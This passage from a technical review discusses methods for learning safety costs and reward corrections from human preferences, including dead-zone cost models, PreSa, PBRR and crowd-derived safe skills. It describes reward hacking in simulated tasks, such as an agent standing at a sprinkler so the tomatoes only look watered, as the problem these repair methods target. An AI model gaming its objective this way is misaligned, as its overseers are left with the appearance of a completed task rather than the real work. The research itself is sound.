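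*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that inconsistent answers can reveal how much costs differ, as well as their order, if people make the random errors that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. But this helps little with extreme outcomes. Under the model, a person would prefer the drive with a cost of 44 to the one with a cost of 3 about once in 640 quadrillion answers, so no real dataset could distinguish that gap of 41 from a gap of 30.

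Safety labels solve only part of the problem. With a limit of 5, the first four drives are safe and the last is unsafe, so the model has to predict more than 5 for the last drive. A prediction of 6 satisfies the label but raises the average to only 2.4. The average exceeds 5 only if the prediction for the last drive exceeds 19.

### The dead zone and the variance term

Li and colleagues therefore push the predicted costs of unsafe trajectories further up. They shift the scale so that the limit is at 0, and write Ĉ for the predicted total cost of a trajectory. With σ again standing for the Bradley–Terry probability, the losses are:

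- Safe trajectory: −ln σ(−Ĉ)
- Unsafe trajectory, ordinary loss: −ln σ(Ĉ)
- Unsafe trajectory, with a dead zone: −ln σ(Ĉ − δ)

The dead zone is the range between 0 and δ, where an unsafe trajectory is on the correct side of the limit but the loss still pushes it strongly upward. It has the same form as the margin some language model developers use for graded preferences. Raising δ from 0 to 1 increases the push on a trajectory from 0.50 to 0.73 at Ĉ = 0, and from 0.05 to 0.12 at Ĉ = 3.

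Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, every unsafe trajectory has a higher predicted cost with the dead zone than without it at every later step of training. They conclude that the learned distribution has a heavier tail, which is true in the sense that more trajectories exceed any given positive cost. But the proof considers only the safety loss and treats each predicted cost as a number that training can adjust independently. It also doesn't show that the worst trajectories move away from the moderately bad ones. The dead zone gives the same δ to a drive with six collisions as to one with 44, so it can correct the average without distinguishing the much worse drive from the other.

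A second addition rewards the model for spreading its predictions out:

L_SNR = −ζ × Var(Ĉ) / H

Var(Ĉ) is the variance of the predicted costs in a batch, H is the entropy of the preference labels (how mixed they are), and ζ sets the strength. If the predicted costs are nearly equal, the agent gets little indication of which behaviour to change. Li and colleagues show that a larger variance raises the upper bound on the size of the policy's gradient, although this doesn't guarantee a larger gradient.

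In a simulated task where a robot had to reach a goal, the robot learned faster with a ζ of 0.001. Halfway through training, the average cost was 18.4 with the ζ term and 24.8 without it, against a limit of 20. By the end, the costs were almost the same, but the return was 23.4 with the term and 20.7 without it. A ζ of 0.01 made training unstable, and the final return fell to 6.5.

### Training before and during deployment of the policy

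The cost model first trains on 18,000 comparisons of recorded trajectories, with δ fixed at a value such as 1. The agent then trains against the cost model, and 2,000 further comparisons of the agent's own behaviour keep the model up to date.

During the second stage, the algorithm also adjusts δ. It compares the share of trajectories that the model predicts to be unsafe with the share labelled unsafe, and changes δ to reduce the difference. Li and colleagues tested this in two tasks. With the first stage alone, the average cost was 22.7 against a limit of 20 in one task and 37.5 against a limit of 35 in the other. Adding the second stage lowered the averages to 18.5 and 34.9, both below the limits.

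However, the share of unsafe trajectories doesn't show how bad they are. In the five-drive example, a model that predicts 6 for the worst drive marks one drive in five as unsafe, which matches the labels. So δ would not change, even though the average would still be far too low.

### Results with simulated answers

Li and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. Three robots had to run forward without exceeding a speed limit, and the cost was the number of time steps spent above it. In the other three tasks, a robot had to reach a goal, push a box or press buttons, and the cost was the number of collisions.

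The experiments compared four ways of obtaining the cost. One used the true cost as a benchmark. The others were the paper's own method, a plain Bradley–Terry version adapted from *Safe RLHF*, and RLSF, an earlier method that learns whether each step is safe or unsafe. Each entry gives the average return, then the average true cost, over five training runs.

| Task and limit | True cost | With dead zone | Plain Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
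|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 5 | 2,619; 4.8 | 2,367; 4.7 | 2,494; 5.6 | 2,084; 3.3 |
| Walker2d, 5 | 3,057; 4.9 | 2,659; 4.6 | 2,807; 4.9 | 2,415; 3.7 |
| Humanoid, 5 | 5,876; 5.0 | 5,247; 4.9 | 5,948; 5.9 | 4,816; 4.1 |
| Goal, 20 | 23.5; 20.7 | 23.4; 18.5 | 24.3; 27.0 | 5.8; 8.2 |
| Push, 35 | 4.8; 36.2 | 3.2; 34.9 | 4.1; 41.9 | 1.1; 20.1 |
| Button, 40 | 9.0; 38.3 | 8.7; 37.5 | 9.0; 50.8 | −2.0; 4.3 |

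The average cost was under the limit in all six tasks with the dead zone, while the plain version exceeded the limit in five. RLSF stayed well under every limit but overestimated costs so much that the robot achieved little in the last three tasks.

The Button task gives the clearest evidence for the argument about rankings. The plain model predicted an average cost of −0.5, just within its learned limit of 0, while the robot's true cost was 50.8, above the limit of 40. Yet this model was slightly more accurate than the one with the dead zone, at 82 per cent compared with 80. A designer who chose by accuracy would have picked the model that led to more collisions.

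The case is weaker for the running robots, whose costs may have had fewer extreme values. On Walker2d, the plain version stayed within the limit and had the higher return. Results also varied between runs. On Button, the average cost with the dead zone was 37.5 with a spread of 5.7, so some of the five robots may well have exceeded 40.

Li and colleagues also tested their method on two motorway-driving tasks, where it kept the cost at 0.07 and 0.08, below the limit of 0.1, while the plain version exceeded the limit. In a small test on a language model, with a second language model judging the answers, their method won 82 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness and *Safe RLHF* won 77 per cent.

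For the robots and cars, a program gave all the answers from the true costs without error, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation. At the roughly eight seconds per answer that people needed for clips of the racing car, 20,000 answers would take 44 hours, and whole episodes take longer to watch than 20-step clips. People would also find the safety labels hard to give. The program marked an episode as unsafe if its total cost exceeded the limit, so a person labelling the Button task would have to count up to 40 collisions and know that the limit was 40.

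### Learning a safe policy without a cost model

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, object to learning a reward model and a cost model before the policy, because small errors in both accumulate over a long task and the agent then trains on them. Their method, PreSa, learns the policy directly from pairs of recorded clips. For each pair, a person says which clip makes better progress and whether each clip is safe, without having to rank the clips by harm.

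PreSa first trains a reference policy to imitate all the recordings, safe and unsafe. It then trains a new policy and scores each clip by how much more likely the new policy makes the recorded actions:

score = β × Σ ln( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )

The sum runs over the steps of the clip, π and π_ref are the probabilities that the new and reference policies give to the recorded action, and β is a scaling factor. The preferences enter through the usual cross-entropy loss, with scores of this kind in place of returns. The safety labels enter as a constraint. If y is +1 for a safe clip and −1 for an unsafe one, then

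P(correct label) = σ( y × (score − average score) )

and the average of this probability over all clips has to reach a set level, such as 0.95. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this.

Suppose β is 1, the average score is 0, and a safe clip has three steps. If the new policy makes each recorded action twice as likely, the clip becomes eight times as likely, and P is 8/9, or 0.89. To reach 0.95, the new policy has to make the clip 19 times as likely. An unsafe clip has to become one-nineteenth as likely.

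This constraint only requires the policy to separate the recorded safe clips from the unsafe ones, so it is not a limit on harm. But a stricter level did reduce harm in practice. On a simulated drone task, raising the level from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 2.21 to 0.72 times the limit, while the reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54. Gong and colleagues also prove that a policy that classifies enough recorded clips correctly will probably do well on new ones. The proof assumes that the new clips come from the same source as the recordings, so it doesn't cover the different situations that a policy will get into if it drives differently.

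### PreSa's results

Gong and colleagues used 38 simulated tasks with 10,000 pairs of clips each, and a program supplied the answers. They expressed each cost as a multiple of the limit and averaged it over three limits. PreSa was safe in 31 of the 38 tasks, compared with 12 for a version of *Safe RLHF* with separate reward and cost models.

They also report that PreSa matches or surpasses methods that have access to the true costs. One of these methods imitated only the recordings whose true cost was under the limit, and it too was safe in 31 tasks. It earned more reward than PreSa in two of the three groups of tasks and less in the third. In the largest group, which has 21 tasks, PreSa's average cost was 1.23 times the limit. The paper's main table gives an average of 0.78 for that group but includes only ten of its tasks.

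On one group of eight tasks, 2,000 of PreSa's 10,000 pairs were enough to bring the average cost below the limit. The average was 2.01 times the limit with 100 pairs, 1.09 times with 500 and 0.84 times with 2,000. Mistakes in the safety labels did more damage. When a program reversed 10 per cent of the labels, PreSa stayed within the limit on all four tasks tested, but with 30 per cent reversed, it exceeded the limit on two.

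In another test, Gong and colleagues removed every pair in which the preferred clip was unsafe. PreSa's average reward on the same eight tasks fell from 0.41 to 0.05, and its cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77 times the limit. Unsafe clips can evidently contain useful information about how to do the task. The severity-weight rule for a single harm discards that information, because people following it can never prefer an unsafe clip to a safe one.

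Real people gave the answers for two driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. For comparison, they also gave overall preferences that considered both progress and safety. Human judges then rated the resulting drives without knowing which method produced them. Task completion is measured relative to PreSa.

| Method | Safe at intersection | Safe at U-turn | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preferences, policy learned directly | 80% | 73% | 0.95 and 0.87 |
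| Separate answers, PreSa | 87% | 83% | 1 and 1 |
| Separate answers, reward and cost models | 70% | 55% | 0.92 and 0.82 |

Gong and colleagues take this as evidence that people should judge progress and safety separately. The evidence is thin because each figure comes from only 30 drives, ten by each of three trained cars. At the intersection, the difference between 80 and 87 per cent is about two drives. PreSa and the version with reward and cost models differed more, although both learned from separate answers. How the algorithm used the answers seems to have mattered more than whether people separated them. PreSa's cars still drove unsafely about one time in seven.

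### Bending the reward

A designer who doesn't want a strict limit can keep one reward but make bad scores count for more. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) do this in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* with the separate scores that developers of language models usually add together. In a plain sum, a high score for helpfulness can offset a very low score for harmlessness.

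They borrow the solution from economics, where a utility function describes how much each additional unit of something is worth. The first loaf of bread matters enormously to a starving person, and the hundredth hardly at all. Their transformation applies this idea to a score r with a threshold τ:

- Above τ: ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or ln(r − τ + 1) if γ is 1
- At or below τ: β × (r − τ)

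The penalty factor β makes scores below the threshold τ count for more, and γ flattens the curve above it. The best settings in the search were β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0, applied only to the harmlessness score.

Suppose one answer scores 6 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for both, so each sums to 2. After the transformation, the first answer scores 6 − 8 = −2 and the second scores 1 + ln 2 = 1.69, so the second ranks higher. But if the first answer's helpfulness rises to 10, its total becomes 2 and it ranks higher again. The transformation gives harm more weight but doesn't limit how much harm helpfulness can offset. It is also linear below the threshold, so a score of −40 counts exactly ten times as much as a score of −4.

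Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter language model in this way and had another language model compare its answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the new model won 75 per cent of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52 per cent on helpfulness. Both parts of the transformation contributed. With the flattening alone, the model often avoided answering and won only 7 per cent of the untied comparisons on helpfulness. With the steeper penalty alone, it won 65 per cent on harmlessness and 60 per cent on helpfulness. The comparisons cover single answers from a small model, so they don't show how a transformed reward would affect a robot over hundreds of steps.

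### Limits compared with weighted labels

In the earlier example with weights of 0.95 and 0.75, three ordinary advantages outweighed one harm. Under a limit, no number of advantages can justify harm beyond the permitted average. This is the main argument for a separate cost, but it holds only if the learned costs have the right average, and plain comparisons don't ensure that when outcomes are heavy-tailed.

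The designer also has to choose the limit, which can determine whether the agent is useful. When Li and colleagues lowered the limit for the Push task from 35 collisions to 20, the return fell from 4.8 to 1.8 even with the true costs. Safety labels can replace a stated limit, but then the labelers need a consistent idea of how much harm is too much.

A cost limit gives the agent no reason to reduce harm that stays below it. In Walker2d with the true costs, raising the limit from 5 to 20 increased the robot's cost from 4.9 to 19.5, but its return rose by less than 1 per cent. A severity weight gives the agent a reason to avoid every harm, including harm that would fall below a limit.

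Binary safe/unsafe labels also lose differences in severity. A drive that goes slightly over the limit gets the same label as one that ends in a serious crash. In *Safe RLHF* and in Li and colleagues' method, people can still rank two unsafe examples, but the ranking gives only their order. In PreSa, people don't judge which of two unsafe clips is worse. Weighted labels preserve differences in severity, but the designer has to set the weights.

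Using several costs, each with its own limit, could restore some of the information about severity. A designer could allow almost no collisions, a few potholes and somewhat more driving on the grass. People already name the worst harm in a pair when they give reasons for their preferences, so those reasons could provide some of the labels. Someone would still have to say which clip contained that harm and whether lesser harms also occurred. All of this depends on asking about progress and harm separately, which *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes as less realistic than learning from answers that mix the two.

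## Adding preferences to an incomplete reward function

A designer often has a written reward function that describes the task well but leaves out a harm. The racing function from earlier, for example, has no term for hitting another car. Replacing it with a reward model would waste what it already contains, because people would have to teach the model again that progress is good. The designer can instead keep the written function and learn only what is missing:

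r(s, a, s′) = r_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here s′ is the next state and g is the correction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that any true reward function can be written this way, since g can be the difference between it and the incomplete one. If the incomplete function omits only collisions, g is zero except where the car hits something, so learning g may take fewer answers than learning a whole reward function.

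### A correction learned in the usual way

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) train such a correction with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. They rescale the written reward to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a neural network then adds or subtracts up to 1 point at each step.

They compared this with PEBBLE, an established method that learns the whole reward from comparisons. In one test, five volunteers gave 400 answers about a simulated robot arm that had to open a window. The written reward measured only how close the hand was to the object. With the correction, the arm learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE. However, the screen displayed each clip's total reward as a guide, so the volunteers may not have relied entirely on their own judgement. In another test, a program supplied the answers during simulated training,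 and a physical arm then had to pick up a cube and bring it to a target. After 800,000 training steps, the arm succeeded in 95 per cent of trials with the correction and in none with PEBBLE.

The limit of 1 point could be a problem in tasks with serious harm to avoid, which these tasks did not have. In the racing experiments, the car trained with equal weights earned 10 points on roughly one step in four, so its reward per step had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Even if the correction subtracted the maximum from a step with a crash and added it to an ordinary step, the difference would be about 8.6 points on the original scale, less than the reward for one patch of track. To penalise a crash more heavily, the correction would have to lower the reward for many of the steps around it.

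### Comparing the agent with a reference policy

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, is meant for written functions that lead to very bad behaviour. It works in rounds:

1. An algorithm trains a policy on the written function plus the current correction, which starts at zero.
2. This policy and a reference policy each produce k trajectories.
3. A person compares every trajectory from one policy with every trajectory from the other, which gives k² answers.
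4. A neural network learns a new correction from all the answers so far.

The reference policy can be an older controller or a policy that imitates a few human demonstrations. It doesn't have to do the task well, but it should behave differently from an agent that exploits the written reward function.

A small gridworld shows why this contrast helps. The agent has to water tomatoes by visiting their squares, but the written reward function also gives points for standing at a sprinkler, where the tomatoes only look watered. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied the method from *Residual Reward Models*, the agent went straight to the sprinkler. The method compares the agent's own trajectories with each other, and people prefer the ones that happen to pass more tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler. The correction therefore raised the reward for squares near the sprinkler, and the agent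 never tried the tomatoes elsewhere. With a reference policy that waters a few tomatoes and ignores the sprinkler, people have a better trajectory to choose in the comparison.

### Lowering the score of the worse behaviour

When a person's preference contradicts the written reward function, more than one correction can fix the ranking. Suppose the reference car covers 25 patches without a crash and scores 250, while the trained car covers 30 patches, hits another car and scores 300. The person prefers the drive without the crash. The correction could subtract 55 points from the drive with the crash or add 55 to the other one.

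PBRR favours subtraction. Its loss has three parts, where g(τ) is the total correction over a trajectory:

L = L_pref + λ₁ × A + λ₂ × B

- L_pref is the usual cross-entropy loss, applied to the written reward plus the correction.
- A is the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over pairs that the written function already ranks correctly. It discourages changes where none seem necessary.
- B is the average of g(τ)² for the preferred trajectory in pairs that the written function ranks wrongly. It discourages raising the score of the better behaviour.

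In the example, adding 55 points to the clean drive gives the same L_pref as subtracting 55 from the drive with the crash. Adding the points makes B equal to 55², or 3,025, while subtracting them leaves B at zero, so training lowers the score of the drive with the crash.

This is particularly well suited to a reward function that omits the penalty for a harm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a written function overly optimistic if it never gives less than the true reward. A function whose only fault is a missing penalty fits that description, because it gives too much reward where the harm occurs and the correct reward everywhere else.

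Raising the score of the better behaviour would teach the agent to copy the reference policy. This happened in the gridworld when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used L_pref alone. The agent began visiting only the three tomatoes that the reference policy watered. If the correction only lowers scores, the agent still has an incentive to try new behaviour that the written reward function rates highly.

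In a favourable case, one human answer is enough to steer the agent away from harm. Suppose an agent chooses once among 100 options. The written reward function ranks a harmful option first and the best option second, and the reference policy chooses a mediocre one. The person prefers the mediocre option to the harmful one, so the correction lowers the harmful option's score and the agent chooses the best option. If the person compared random pairs, the harmful option would take 50 comparisons on average to appear.

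But the same rule can stop the repair too early. If the agent's next choice is better than the reference policy's but still not the best, people prefer it, the written function already ranks it higher, and the loss discourages any further change. A theorem in the paper has the same limitation, since it states only that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The theorem also assumes error-free answers about every pair, based on how far each action falls short of the best one available, whereas the answers in the experiments contained random errors and depended on total reward.

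PBRR corrects harms that make the agent lose comparisons with the reference policy. A car that sometimes scrapes a parked car but otherwise drives much better than a hesitant reference car might win most comparisons, so people would have little opportunity to object to the scrapes.

### Four tasks with faulty rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks that other researchers had used to study reward hacking. A program compared whole trajectories using the true reward, except in the insulin task, where it compared thirds of trajectories.

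| Task | Fault in the written function | Reference policy | Answers per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | Gives points for standing at the sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |
| Merging onto a motorway | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Imitates a few drives by a model of human driving | 361 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment before health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
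| Setting lockdown rules | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Imitates measures that governments took | 6,241 |

After two rounds, PBRR performed substantially better than every baseline in every task except motorway merging, where it matched a method that learns the whole reward from scratch. Two rounds required 722 answers for the tomatoes and 12,482 for the lockdown rules. At eight seconds each, as for the racing clips, these answers would take 1.6 and 28 hours, though whole trajectories would take longer to watch. The 6,241 answers in one lockdown round involve only 158 trajectories, so a person might save time by ranking the trajectories instead.

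By the end of training, PBRR matched or beat every baseline in all four tasks, and its results changed less from round to round in three of them. With only three training runs per method, it was significantly better than each baseline in at least one round in every task except motorway merging. That standard is easy to meet, since each task had several rounds in which a difference could appear. The baseline from *Residual Reward Models* also kept its 1-point limit on the correction, which may have hurt its performance.

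In the tomato task, the method that learned from scratch produced an agent that stayed at a single tomato and collected the reward repeatedly, although the true reward counts only the first visit. The method had received 1,800 answers, all consistent with visiting more tomato squares being better. PBRR avoided this mistake, and both its comparisons and its loss seem to have mattered. With the ordinary loss, PBRR performed worse and less stably in all four tasks. Adding the new loss to the other repair methods did not make them as efficient as PBRR, except in motorway merging.

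Performance was largely unchanged when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the reference policy with an untrained network that acted more or less at random. They conclude that it is more important for a reference policy to take the agent to different situations than to be skilled. Acting at random is harmless in a simulator, but a designer who needs recordings from a real car would still want a safe reference policy.

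PBRR can also correct faults other than excess rewards. When the written function wrongly penalised three of nine tomatoes, PBRR needed more answers but eventually came close to the best possible result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs, so the preference for subtraction fades as answers accumulate.

### Why severity weights don't transfer directly

PBRR uses plain labels, so it doesn't grade severity. Its cross-entropy loss would accept weighted labels, but the written function's units would distort them.

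In the earlier example, the drive with the crash scored 300 and the clean one 250. A severity weight of 0.98 sets a target gap of 3.89 in favour of the clean drive, so the crash needs a correction of −53.89. A weight of 0.75 sets a target gap of 1.10 and needs a correction of −51.10. These penalties differ by less than 3 points, while a single patch of track is worth 10. The penalty would therefore depend almost entirely on how much extra progress the crashing car made in the comparisons. A designer could divide the written rewards by 100 first, but would then have another number to choose.

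### Different goals and a shared dislike of harm

PBRR needs new answers from people for every task. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Qian Lin and Daniel Brown try to reuse answers that people gave about other tasks. They assume that people want different things but dislike the same unsafe states. For example, one person might prefer a fast car and another a slow one, but neither wants the car to leave the road.

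The method divides each person's reward at a step into a personal part, which depends on that person's goal, and a shared part, which is −K in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The designer has written a reward for a new task, but it has no safety term. The designer wants to add the shared part but does not know what it is.

If K is large enough, everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. Let L be the number of steps and m the largest personal reward, positive or negative, that anyone assigns to a step. The worst safe trajectory then scores at least −L × m, and the best unsafe one scores at most L × m − K. Safety always wins if:

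K > 2 × L × m

For a 20-step clip with personal rewards between −1 and 1 per step, the penalty K has to exceed 40. The worst safe clip scores −20. With K at 41, the best clip with one unsafe step scores 20 − 41 = −21, so everyone prefers the safe clip. With K at 30, the unsafe clip scores −10, and someone might prefer it to the safe one. For a whole drive of 1,000 steps, K has to exceed 2,000.

Lin and Brown then prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited answers from such a crowd ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. With enough data, the model orders trajectories by the share of comparisons they win, averaged across people. A trajectory that everyone prefers to another wins a larger share of comparisons, so it ranks higher.

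The theorem treats all unsafe states alike. If harms have different penalties, the guarantee covers only those above the threshold. With 20-step clips, people would always prefer a clean clip to one with a collision if the penalty for a collision were 60. They could still disagree about a clip with driving on the grass if the penalty for that were 5.

The experiments didn't meet the theorem's condition. Lin and Brown set the penalty K to 10, because larger values harmed exploration, and mostly used 64-step clips. In one task, a ball has to move at a target speed without crossing two boundary lines. Each step is worth at most 1 point, so the theorem would require K to exceed 128. A simulated user who wants a speed of 5 scores a clip at that speed with five unsafe steps at up to 64 − (5 × 10) = 14 points, but a safe clip in which the ball stands still at only about 5, and so prefers the unsafe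 clip. The good results described below therefore depended on favourable data, because the theorem's guarantee didn't apply.

### Why adding the learned reward isn't enough

An obvious way to use the crowd's reward model is to mix it with the written reward:

r_mixed = (1 − ω) × r_task + ω × r_learned

The designer has to choose the mixing weight ω, and there may be no good choice. Suppose a shortcut through an unsafe area gains 10 points of task reward and loses 4 points of learned reward. The agent avoids the shortcut only if ω is above 0.71. Suppose also that slow driving gains 2 points of learned reward because most of the crowd liked it, while the new task gives 4 points for driving fast. The agent drives fast only if ω is below 0.67, so no value of ω produces an agent that both avoids the shortcut and drives fast.

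The shortcut illustrates a problem of scale. Lin and Brown found that learned rewards were often much larger than task rewards. They standardised the learned rewards and penalised large ones, but the results still depended heavily on ω. The preference for slow driving is a separate problem, because the reward model learned the majority's goal along with the shared dislike of harm.

A second theorem describes when a majority takes over completely. For n possible trajectories, the learned ranking is identical to one group's ranking if that group's share of the answers exceeds:

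(n − 1) / (N + n)

N is the smallest number of trajectories that the group ranks between any two that the crowd disagrees about. With ten trajectories and an N of 4, the threshold is 9/14, or 64 per cent. If the crowd disagrees about two neighbours in the ranking, N is 0 and the threshold is 90 per cent. Real tasks have so many possible trajectories that the threshold will usually be close to 100 per cent, so the theorem rarely applies directly.

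Even a majority well below that threshold can influence the reward model. Lin and Brown trained a reward model on data in which users who wanted a speed of 0 gave ten times as many answers as users who wanted a speed of 5. The model still rewarded safe clips more than unsafe ones, but it also rewarded slow movement too much.

### Combining safe skills

Lin and Brown propose combining behaviours instead of rewards. A network called an encoder converts 16 comparisons from one person into a code of four numbers that summarises the person's goal. A second network learns the behaviour that a person with a given code would prefer. Each code thus selects a skill, such as moving slowly or quickly between the boundary lines.

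For a new task, a high-level policy chooses a code at each step, and the fixed skill network turns the code into an action. The high-level policy learns from the task reward alone. If every skill avoids unsafe states, switching between skills should avoid them too. An additional term in the policy's loss discourages codes unlike those common in the crowd data, since an unfamiliar code might produce unsafe behaviour.

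Lin and Brown tested two versions on six simulated tasks. One learns a reward model for each code and then trains the skills on it, and the other learns the skills directly from the comparisons. The table lists the average return, followed by the average number of safety violations, over three training runs. The "true penalty" column shows results for a benchmark that had access to the real safety signal.

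| Task | True penalty | Task reward only | Mixed, ω = 0.5 | Skills via reward model | Skills learned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target past hazards | 18.8; 0.1 | 19.7; 2.2 | 14.8; 0.2 | 18.3; 0.4 | 18.2; 0.2 |
| Run between boundaries | 94.7; 0.0 | 93.7; 67.4 | 93.5; 0.0 | 82.1; 0.0 | 86.1; 0.0 |
| Circle between boundaries | 149.8; 0.0 | 185.5; 63.0 | 161.1; 0.0 | 136.9; 0.0 | 137.6; 0.0 |
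| Ant with a speed limit | 2,307; 0.8 | 2,861; 488.1 | 1,753; 38.2 | 2,058; 0.6 | 1,747; 3.5 |
| Swimmer with a speed limit | 42.7; 0.0 | 100.0; 27.4 | 35.8; 0.0 | 37.7; 0.0 | 42.4; 0.1 |
| HalfCheetah with a speed limit | 2,689; 0.0 | 5,166; 696.3 | 1,060; 74.2 | 2,582; 2.7 | 2,453; 12.3 |

Both versions removed most of the violations that occurred with the task reward alone. In the two tasks with boundaries, mixing was as safe as using skills and earned a higher return, so the evidence for skills comes mainly from the other tasks. In HalfCheetah, skills earned more than twice the return of the mixed reward and caused far fewer violations.

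The skills were also less sensitive than mixing to a dominant majority. When one group gave ten times as many answers as each of the others, the average return for mixing fell from 1.07 to 0.93 times the benchmark's, while both versions with skills lost 0.02 or less. The figures for mixing average ten values of ω, including some that no designer would pick, so they understate how well a well-tuned mixture would do. In HalfCheetah, however, violations with the directly learned skills rose from about 3 to 14 per cent of the number with the task reward alone when the groups became unequal.

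A small language test gave a similar result. An agent chose between pairs of answers about pets, and some answers contained harmful statements. It chose a harmful answer 24 per cent of the time with the task reward alone and 22 per cent with a mixing weight of 0.25. With skills, it never chose a harmful answer, and it scored 0.75 on the task. That is about the highest score possible without choosing harmful answers, because the task reward favoured the harmful answer in roughly a quarter of the test pairs.

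The method needs far more answers than PBRR. Each goal had 5,000 sets of 16 comparisons, and each task had two or four goals, so a program supplied 160,000 or 320,000 answers per task. A person taking eight seconds per answer would need more than 350 hours for the smaller number, although many people could share the work and the answers could be reused for many later tasks. Using fewer answers hurt safety more than task performance. Smaller sets also hurt safety, because the encoder could then misinterpret a preference for the less unsafe of two clips as a personal goal.

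### A good comparison or a common standard

PBRR depends on a reference policy that exposes the harm the reward function omits. If the trained car and the reference car both pass too close to cyclists, the comparisons may never reveal the fault, however many answers people give. But PBRR doesn't require a crowd to agree on a definition of safety, and people judge behaviour in the task that the agent will perform.

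The crowd method requires people to agree about what is unsafe, though it doesn't need a reference policy. Since the high-level policy learns only from the task reward, training encourages it to choose the least careful person's skills whenever carelessness increases that reward. Lin and Brown acknowledge that inconsistent standards become more likely as a crowd grows. If users tolerate different total amounts of harm, they agree at most that harm above the most permissive limit is unacceptable.

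Even that limit can fail when the agent switches between skills. In Lin and Brown's example, one skill causes a harm at the first step and another causes a harm at the second. Each skill alone causes one harm, but an agent that switches from the first skill to the other causes both. Keeping the same skill for longer reduces the problem but leaves fewer ways to combine skills for a new task.

The skills must also cover what the new task requires. If the crowd has only compared driving on dry roads, its preferences may not provide a skill for driving on ice, and the high-level policy can't create one.

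One of Lin and Brown's baselines suggests a simpler solution. They trained a reward model on answers based only on safety and added it to the task reward. Across the six tasks, the average return was 1.04 times the benchmark's, with 1 per cent of the violations that occurred with the task reward alone. Adding the two rewards worked well once the answers no longer reflected anyone's personal goals. Asking people for the reason behind each preference could help designers identify the preferences based on harm and learn a correction from those. Neither PBRR nor the crowd method collects reasons, so neither study tested this combination.

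## Where severity grades come from and how reliable people's answers are

A stated reason identifies the harm behind a preference, but someone still has to decide how serious that harm is. In the racing experiments, the designer decides this by fixing the weights in advance, so people can't indicate in their answers that one collision was much worse than another.

The labelers could instead grade each case themselves, as annotators do for language models. An algorithm could also tune the weights. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest an evolution strategy, which tries a batch of settings, keeps the best ones and then tries new settings near them. Nobody would have to answer the questions again, because a fixed rule turns the reasons into labels. But each setting would need a newly trained reward model and enough test drives to count the harms. People would also still have to decide how bad each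 harm is, by setting an acceptable number of collisions or potholes instead of a weight for each.

### Three levels of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF

Language-model safety has produced far more graded data than driving has. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, graded 265,000 pairs of a question and an answer. Language models wrote all the answers and most of the 44,600 questions, many of which ask for something harmful. Annotators marked each pair as safe or unsafe and assigned the unsafe ones to any of 19 categories that applied, such as violence, cybercrime or environmental damage. They also gave every unsafe pair one of three severity levels:

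| Level | Definition | Share of unsafe pairs | Found by classifier | Correct when assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social effect, nothing illegal; people can deal with it themselves | 13.5% | 47% | 52% |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, up to death; needs professionals or the government | 72.5% | 85% | 77% |
| Severe | Large-scale harm to groups; needs national or international resources | 14% | 64% | 71% |

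The last two columns describe a classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on these grades. Its overall accuracy was 85 per cent, but it gave more than a third of the severe cases a lower grade or none.

The levels depend mainly on how many people a harm affects and who has to respond. On this scale, a car that kills one pedestrian would cause moderate harm, and so would a car that breaks a pedestrian's leg. A designer of driving software would need finer distinctions between harms to one person.

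Even detailed definitions leave room for disagreement. In one example from the annotation guidelines, a user asks how to punish a schoolmate by force, and the answer recommends an ambush with an iron rod. The guidelines grade this as minor because the injuries are unlikely to be life-threatening, even though the definition of minor harm excludes anything illegal.

GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, labelled each pair first and explained its choice. A team of 28 annotators then revised the labels. GPT-4 also checked a fifth of every batch, and the whole batch went back for relabelling if fewer than 80 per cent of the sampled labels passed. Quality controllers and researchers checked further samples. Agreement ranged from 82 to 86 per cent between GPT-4 and the various groups of people, and from 84 to 88 per cent between the groups.

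These figures probably overstate how often people would agree on their own, since the annotators saw GPT-4's label and reasoning before deciding. Ji and colleagues also don't separate agreement on severity from agreement on other labels. Nearly three quarters of the unsafe pairs are at one severity level, so two people who assigned levels at random in the same proportions would agree 56 per cent of the time.

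The grades were used to train the classifier, which can filter a chatbot's answers, but not to set weights in the chatbot's reward. Ji and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings and safe/unsafe labels, as in *Safe RLHF*. The cost model's scores still followed people's safety ratings fairly closely in a separate test.

### Ordering answers under a written policy

The same chatbot answer can be more severe in one setting than in another. A film studio may accept violence that a language school would not. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a reward model that reads a written safety policy and the conversation, then scores the last answer. An operator can change the policy without retraining the model.

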